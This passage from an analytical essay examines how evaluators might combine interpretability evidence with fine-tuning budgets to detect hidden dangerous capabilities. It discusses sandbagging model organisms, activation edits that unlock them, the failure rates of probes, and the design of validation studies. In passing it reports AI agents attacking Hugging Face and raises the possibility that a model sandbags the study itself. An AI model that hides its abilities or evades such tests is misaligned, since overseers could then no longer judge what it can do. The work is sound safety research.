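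OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Redaction could particularly damage a mechanistic verdict. If a report gave an edge overlap of 0.18 but redacted the cutoff, readers could not interpret the number. Redaction could affect effort limits too, because Anthropic regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. A developer could announce that it spent 1% of its training cost on elicitation but refuse to reveal the training cost.

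Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. But it will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

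An evaluator that refuses payment can still face pressure. METR takes no money for this work, but it discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies provide access and tokens (free use of their models). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw the access and partly because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

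There is some evidence for this concern. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both organisations said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders back influenced their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also said that they stood by the findings and had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

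However, METR (2026) concluded in a May review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about the risks of automated AI research. Among other things, it criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. METR was therefore willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs, at least when it could examine the evidence.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on fees from the company it assesses. This would help with paid evaluators like Accenture, but the companies would still decide who gets the model weights.

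## How could a rule combine internal evidence with effort limits?

Nobody appears to have published a hybrid rule that uses evidence from inside a model to help decide how much fine-tuning evaluators apply. The nearest proposals concern safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a model is safe. One premise of the inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) is that fine-tuning reliably brings out the capabilities the proxy tasks require. Another is that the model will remain incapable even as it learns or changes after release.

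*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops such an argument for cyberattacks. It treats supervised fine-tuning as evidence of adequate elicitation, and asks developers to document the process and submit transcripts to independent reviewers. The argument also requires a claim that the developer has identified every important reason elicitation might fall short. A mechanistic test could help check that claim, for example by finding an ability that the fine-tuning missed.

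Other proposals give internal evidence a larger but vaguer role. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will need it more once they can no longer argue that a model is incapable of causing serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that interpretability could support a safety case if it were thorough enough, but lists methods that beat behavioural baselines as a research goal. Anthropic sketched several safety cases in 2024, including one based on interpretability, and called them hypothetical examples, not policy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that safety decisions explicitly include an assessment of understanding.

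These proposals use internal evidence to support a conclusion about safety, not to set a training budget. The four rules below are therefore new combinations of parts that other people have tested or suggested.

### Four rules and three models

Suppose evaluators are judging three models and set the effort limit at $1 million because the likely attacker has that much. The first model hides its skill at finding security flaws, and bringing the skill out by reinforcement learning would cost $3 million. The second can't keep track of released memory, but learns to do so from examples costing $5,000. The third can do every step of a cyberattack but never puts the steps together, and training it to do so would cost $2 million.

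The table shows which of these abilities each rule would count as dangerous. It assumes a mechanistic test that always correctly identifies whether the components behind an ability are old or new.

| Rule | Hidden skill ($3 million) | Taught skill ($5,000) | New combination ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effort limit decides, and internal evidence only explains | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
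| Signs of reuse extend the budget to $5 million | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Internal evidence can raise the capability estimate but never lower it | Counts | Counts | Counts, if old parts are enough |
| Signs of new machinery permit an early stop | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

### Using internal evidence only to explain

The explanation-only rule is closest to current practice. A developer gains nothing by searching for a convenient circuit, because no circuit can change the verdict. The rule suits evaluations of misuse by people who have the weights, since they care only about how much the training costs. But the rule misses the hidden skill, which a deployed model might use unprompted.

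The explanation can still affect what evaluators do next, such as how hard they look for a prompt that works without training. It could also make a risk report more informative. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's sabotage capabilities. Analyzing the model's internals might have helped readers judge whether the model more likely lacked the relevant skills or had skills that elicitation had missed.

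Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a reason to keep internal evidence in this supporting role. Redwood doubts that an alarming probe reading, without any example of the model behaving badly, would persuade the relevant people to take strong action, even if the method had excellent theoretical and empirical support. The post is about misaligned models, but internal evidence of a dangerous capability would probably also fail to persuade a company to cancel a release.

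### Extending the budget

Under the extension rule, evaluators keep training past the usual limit if they find signs that the model is using something it already had. The hidden skill doesn't appear within the first $1 million of training, so they need those signs while the model is still failing. They would therefore have to rely on tests of the original model, such as a probe.

The extension also needs a cap. Nearly any task reuses the components that read the question and format the answer, so a rule that allowed unlimited training after any sign of reuse would bring back the trivialization problem. With a cap of $5 million, a false alarm costs up to $4 million in unnecessary training, and it can also produce the wrong verdict if the extra training teaches the model something new.

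The new combination in the table illustrates this, because the original model already has the parts and the test therefore detects reuse, but the longer training teaches the model to put them together. An attacker with $1 million could not achieve that success. It is also poor evidence that the original model would combine the steps unprompted.

Evaluators could reduce the problem by limiting the extension to updates too small to teach the model much. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovers 95% of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Ten thousand parameters at 16 bits each hold at most 160,000 bits, which is too little to teach a whole subject but enough to teach a short missing rule.

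### Raising the estimate but never lowering it

The raise-only rule has the best experimental support, because researchers have sometimes restored a hidden ability without any fine-tuning. Tan, Le and Williams-King (*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, 2026) built 48 models, each with seven to eight billion weights, that gave wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions under certain conditions, such as when the prompt lacked a password.

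For each model, they recorded the activations on 40 pairs of prompts, one version answered honestly and the other with the model holding back. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$. They then ran the model in its underperforming state and changed the activations $h$ at a single layer:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h + (t - h^{\top}v)\,v,$$

where $t$ is the average position along $v$ when the model answers honestly. The edit moves the activations to that position and leaves everything else about them alone. It restored the ability in 28 of the 33 models that used a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to hide it. The median recovery was 96% of the gap between the honest and underperforming scores.

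Tan and colleagues explain this by proposing that early layers write an underperformance signal along $v$, which a later layer reads when it selects the answer. An edit fails if it comes before the last write, because the network writes the signal again, or if it comes after the answer has been selected.

The edit uses the same direction and position for every question, so it can't supply the answers. If the edited model answers correctly, that is therefore strong evidence that it already had the ability. The correct answers also meet Redwood's demand for behavioural evidence, since anyone can observe them.

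However, the edit failed at every layer in the 15 models that had also undergone circuit breaking, which alters many layers at once. Tan and colleagues restored these models' abilities by replaying attention data saved from a prompt with the password. That method requires a password, and even the simpler edit requires knowing how to make the model answer honestly. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model knows neither. The ability may still be there when such an edit fails, so it makes sense that a failure can't lower the estimate.

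The raise-only rule also counts the taught skill, because evidence of new machinery has no effect under this rule. This is the right result for a thief with $5,000, but it overstates what the deployed model could do unprompted. For the new combination, the result depends on what the edit contains. If researchers patch in activations that carry the order of the steps, they have given the model the plan, so the rule should count only edits that contain no information about the task.

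False alarms also accumulate under this rule, because each added test is another chance to raise the estimate by mistake. Evaluators would need to fix the list of tests in advance. The developer shouldn't choose the tests, because it benefits from having few or weak ones.

### Stopping early

The early-stop rule would save the most money. Evaluators compare the circuits after, say, 100 examples. If the improvement comes from new circuits, they stop, reasoning that more training would only teach the model more.

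This rule can lead to the most serious mistake, which is declaring a model safe when it has a hidden dangerous skill. This can happen if the test wrongly indicates new machinery, perhaps because the search found a different circuit from the one the original model would have used. The evaluators then stop at a low score and never see the high score that would have revealed their mistake. Under the other three rules, fine-tuning continues to the usual limit whatever the internal evidence shows, so a wrong result may waste money or delay a release, but the ordinary test still takes place.

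If attackers have the weights, stopping fine-tuning early is wrong even if the mechanistic test is perfect, because they could still spend $5,000 to teach the model to track memory. The rule could only make sense for assessing what a deployed model might do without further training.

### One decision from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to publish the weights of the flaw-finding model. The danger threshold is a score of 60%, and the likely attacker has $1 million. Each demonstration is a full analysis written by a specialist and costs $500. Computing costs are small enough to ignore, so the attacker could buy 2,000 demonstrations.

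| Demonstrations | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 5% |
| 1 | $500 | 9% |
| 100 | $50,000 | 34% |
| 2,000 | $1 million | 58% |
| 10,000 | $5 million | 71% |

The single demonstration achieves little, so this doesn't look like a refusal or a formatting problem. The model does much better after 100 demonstrations, but so might a model that learned the task quickly from them.

To measure transfer, the evaluators train a fresh copy on 100 demonstrations that include no memory flaws, then test it only on memory flaws. Its score rises from 5% to 24%, while the score of a control model that saw very little code in pretraining rises from 5% to 12%. The larger gain suggests that the flaw-finding model already contained some information about memory flaws, although it may just be better at learning from code.

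The evaluators then look for a circuit. The original model rarely names the right line, but it can pick the flawed program out of two, so they find the circuit it uses for that. They run this circuit in the copy trained on 100 demonstrations, together with the components that write line numbers, and disable everything else. It scores 25%. The old circuit's share of the gain is

$$\frac{25 - 5}{34 - 5} = \frac{20}{29} \approx 69\%.$$

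They had agreed before starting that a share of at least 50% would count as reuse and a share below 20% as new machinery, so the result counts as reuse.

The extension rule allows five times the usual budget, and the raise-only rule adds 10 points to the score after a finding of reuse. The second column of the table below gives the verdicts in this case. The other two columns give the verdicts if the circuit had looked new, first with the same attacker and then with an attacker who has $5 million.

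| Rule | Reuse, $1 million attacker | New machinery, $1 million attacker | New machinery, $5 million attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-only | 58%: publish | 58%: publish | 71%: withhold |
| Extension | 71%: withhold | 58%: publish | 71%: withhold |
| Raise-only | 68%: withhold | 58%: publish | 71%: withhold |
| Early-stop | 58%: publish | 34%: publish | 34%: publish |

With 500 test programs, a score of 58% has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the model may well be at the threshold. Internal evidence is most useful in close cases like this one. If the score at the limit had been 40%, the raise-only rule would have brought it to only 50%, and the developer would have published the weights.

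Withholding the weights seems the better decision here, because an ability the model already has may become cheaper to elicit after publication. The explanation-only rule doesn't account for this, so an evaluator using it would need to allow for falling costs in some other way, perhaps by assuming an attacker with a larger budget.

In the last column, only the early-stop rule leads the developer to publish a model that the attacker could raise to 71%. The circuit test's result that the machinery was new may have been correct, but it was a mistake to stop fine-tuning.

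### How far the circuit result should move the evaluators

A finding of reuse doesn't prove that the ability was already there. How much it should change the evaluators' minds depends on how often the test gives the same result for abilities that fine-tuning taught. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let $H$ mean that the ability was hidden in the original model, $T$ that fine-tuning taught it, and $R$ that the test indicates reuse. For simplicity, assume that one of the first two is true. Then

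$$P(H \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(R \mid H)\,P(H) + P(R \mid T)\,P(T)}.$$

Suppose the evaluators start with a 30% probability that the ability was hidden. In earlier trials, learning curves like this one were equally common for hidden and taught abilities, so the curve doesn't change the probability. Transfer this strong was twice as common for hidden abilities as for taught ones, which doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46%.

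The circuit test has also been through trials. It indicated reuse for 80% of hidden abilities and, wrongly, for 20% of taught ones. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.46}{0.8 \times 0.46 + 0.2 \times 0.54} \approx 77\%.$$

The next table gives the probability after each possible result.

| Circuit result | How often, if hidden | How often, if taught | Probability that the ability was hidden |
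|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 80% | 20% | 77% |
| Unclear | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| New machinery | 10% | 60% | 12.5% |

How much a finding of reuse raises the probability depends heavily on the test's false-alarm rate. If the test wrongly indicated reuse for only 5% of taught abilities, the finding would raise the probability from 46% to 93%. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, it would rise to just 58%. Real rates can be even higher. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that sandbagging probes flagged 99% of the examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models, and that probes trained against matched harmless models mostly failed on new training runs. A result that appears almost every time should barely change the evaluators' estimate.

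The calculation also treats the transfer score and the circuit result as independent evidence, which they may not be. If fine-tuning made the model read code more carefully, the model might improve on unfamiliar flaws while relying on its old code-reading circuit, and both tests would wrongly point to a hidden skill. Suppose that among taught abilities with strong transfer, the circuit test indicated reuse half the time. The evaluators should then stop at 58% instead of 77%. They can find out how the two results are related only by running both tests on the same trial models.

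### How reliable an early stop would have to be

In the example, a finding of new machinery still leaves a one-in-eight chance that the ability was hidden. Whether the evaluators can accept that depends on what an early stop saves and what a mistake costs. Assume they are assessing what a deployed model might do unprompted, which is the only use for which an early stop could make sense. Stopping at 100 demonstrations instead of 2,000 saves $950,000. Suppose that wrongly clearing a model with a hidden skill would cause $1 billion of harm on average. Stopping is then worthwhile only if

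$$P(H \mid \text{new}) < \frac{\$950{,}000}{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

If the evaluators start from 46% and their test correctly identifies 60% of taught abilities as new, they could reach this level only if the test mistook no more than about 1 in 1,500 hidden abilities for new ones. The invented test makes this mistake with 1 in 10 hidden abilities.

It would also be very hard to show that a test was this reliable. If a test makes no mistakes on $n$ models, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is at most one in 1,500, researchers would need to run the test on about 4,500 models with hidden abilities without an error. Tan and colleagues had 48 models, and the UK's auditing game had ten.

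The requirement is less strict if less is at stake. If a mistake would cost $10 million, the test could misjudge about 7% of hidden abilities and still meet the standard, and 40 models without an error would be enough to show that it did. Stopping early might be reasonable for such a risk, but dangerous-capability evaluations mostly concern much larger harms.

### Building models whose history the examiner knows

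A hybrid rule can use these formulas only with measured error rates. Researchers would have to get those rates from a validation study, running the test on many models with known abilities.

Redwood Research describes a procedure for checking elicitation methods. Researchers build a model that underperforms, apply the elicitation method, and see whether the resulting score predicts what the model does in a stand-in for deployment. They repeat this with other models and other ways of underperforming. To measure false alarms, a study of a mechanistic test would also need models that truly lack the ability.

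Models with hidden abilities are fairly easy to make. Researchers can use password-locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, circuit-broken models like those of Hofstätter and colleagues, and models that learned to underperform through reinforcement learning. The UK's auditing game had useful requirements for the models it included. According to Taylor and colleagues, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. Honest models could score no more than five points below the models they were made from.

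It's harder to be sure that an ability is missing. Shah and colleagues suggest treating a capability as removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Training a model from scratch on filtered data comes closest to meeting that standard, but is expensive. A cheaper option is to invent a skill, such as using a small made-up programming language, then teach it to half of the models and train them to hide it. The other half can't have the skill, because the language didn't exist when they were trained. But a skill learned through brief fine-tuning may be represented differently in the network from one learned in pretraining, so the study shouldn't rely on invented skills alone.

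The study should also include pairs of models that differ in only one respect. An experiment previewed in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* could supply them. When researchers first taught a model multiplication in a different notation, later training on multiplication looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. A good test would use two copies of a model, one with this preparation and one with an equal amount of unrelated training. Because both copies have been fine-tuned, an analyst couldn't pass by detecting fine-tuning in general.

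Some models should know part of the material. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that fine-tuning taught models the identifier codes for medical terms sooner when the original model already weakly associated the term with its code. Labelling every fact "known" or "unknown" would miss these weak associations. A good test should give intermediate results for intermediate cases, or at least rank them correctly.

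### Scoring the analysts

An examiner would keep the key and give the analysts the models in random order. For each model, the analysts would state a probability that the ability was hidden. The examiner could then use the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the ability was hidden and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the auditing game, the auditors' published probabilities work out to 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 after they had fine-tuned the models. Fine-tuning helped, but they would still have done better by answering 50% every time, though the game's own scoring encouraged extreme answers.

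The referee in that game also graded how clearly the auditors explained their evidence, and required a score of at least 4 out of 7 for each accusation. A validation study should do something similar, because a correct result that nobody can follow would be of little use when a developer disputes it.

The study should mainly compare a rule that includes internal evidence with one that uses learning speed alone, at the same cost. Suppose measuring learning curves costs $5,000 per model, and analysts who use only these curves miss 25% of the hidden abilities. Spending another $5,000 on a circuit test reduces this to 15%, but spending it on more learning curves with better demonstrations reduces it to 12%. The circuit test would then be the worse use of the money. The study should therefore report missed abilities and false alarms at several budgets, and count the labour of writing matched prompts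 and reading circuits as well as the computing. It should also test analysts on base models and training runs they have never seen, because they will face these in a real evaluation.

To show that a false-alarm rate is below 5%, the researchers would need about 60 models without the ability and no false alarms among them. For 1%, they would need about 300. Models made from the same original provide less evidence, because the test may make the same error on all of them. Using small models would be cheaper, but someone would then have to show that the error rates hold for larger ones.

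Even a large study would have gaps. Redwood Research points out that every model in such a study underperforms because somebody designed it to, and a model that underperforms as part of its own strategy might work differently. It thinks success on a few very different designs would do much to resolve this concern, particularly if a theory predicted the results. A capable model might also sandbag on the study itself. Researchers can build test cases only for abilities that somebody can already elicit, because otherwise they couldn't confirm that the model has them. The measured error rates would therefore be least informative about abilities that no known method can elicit.
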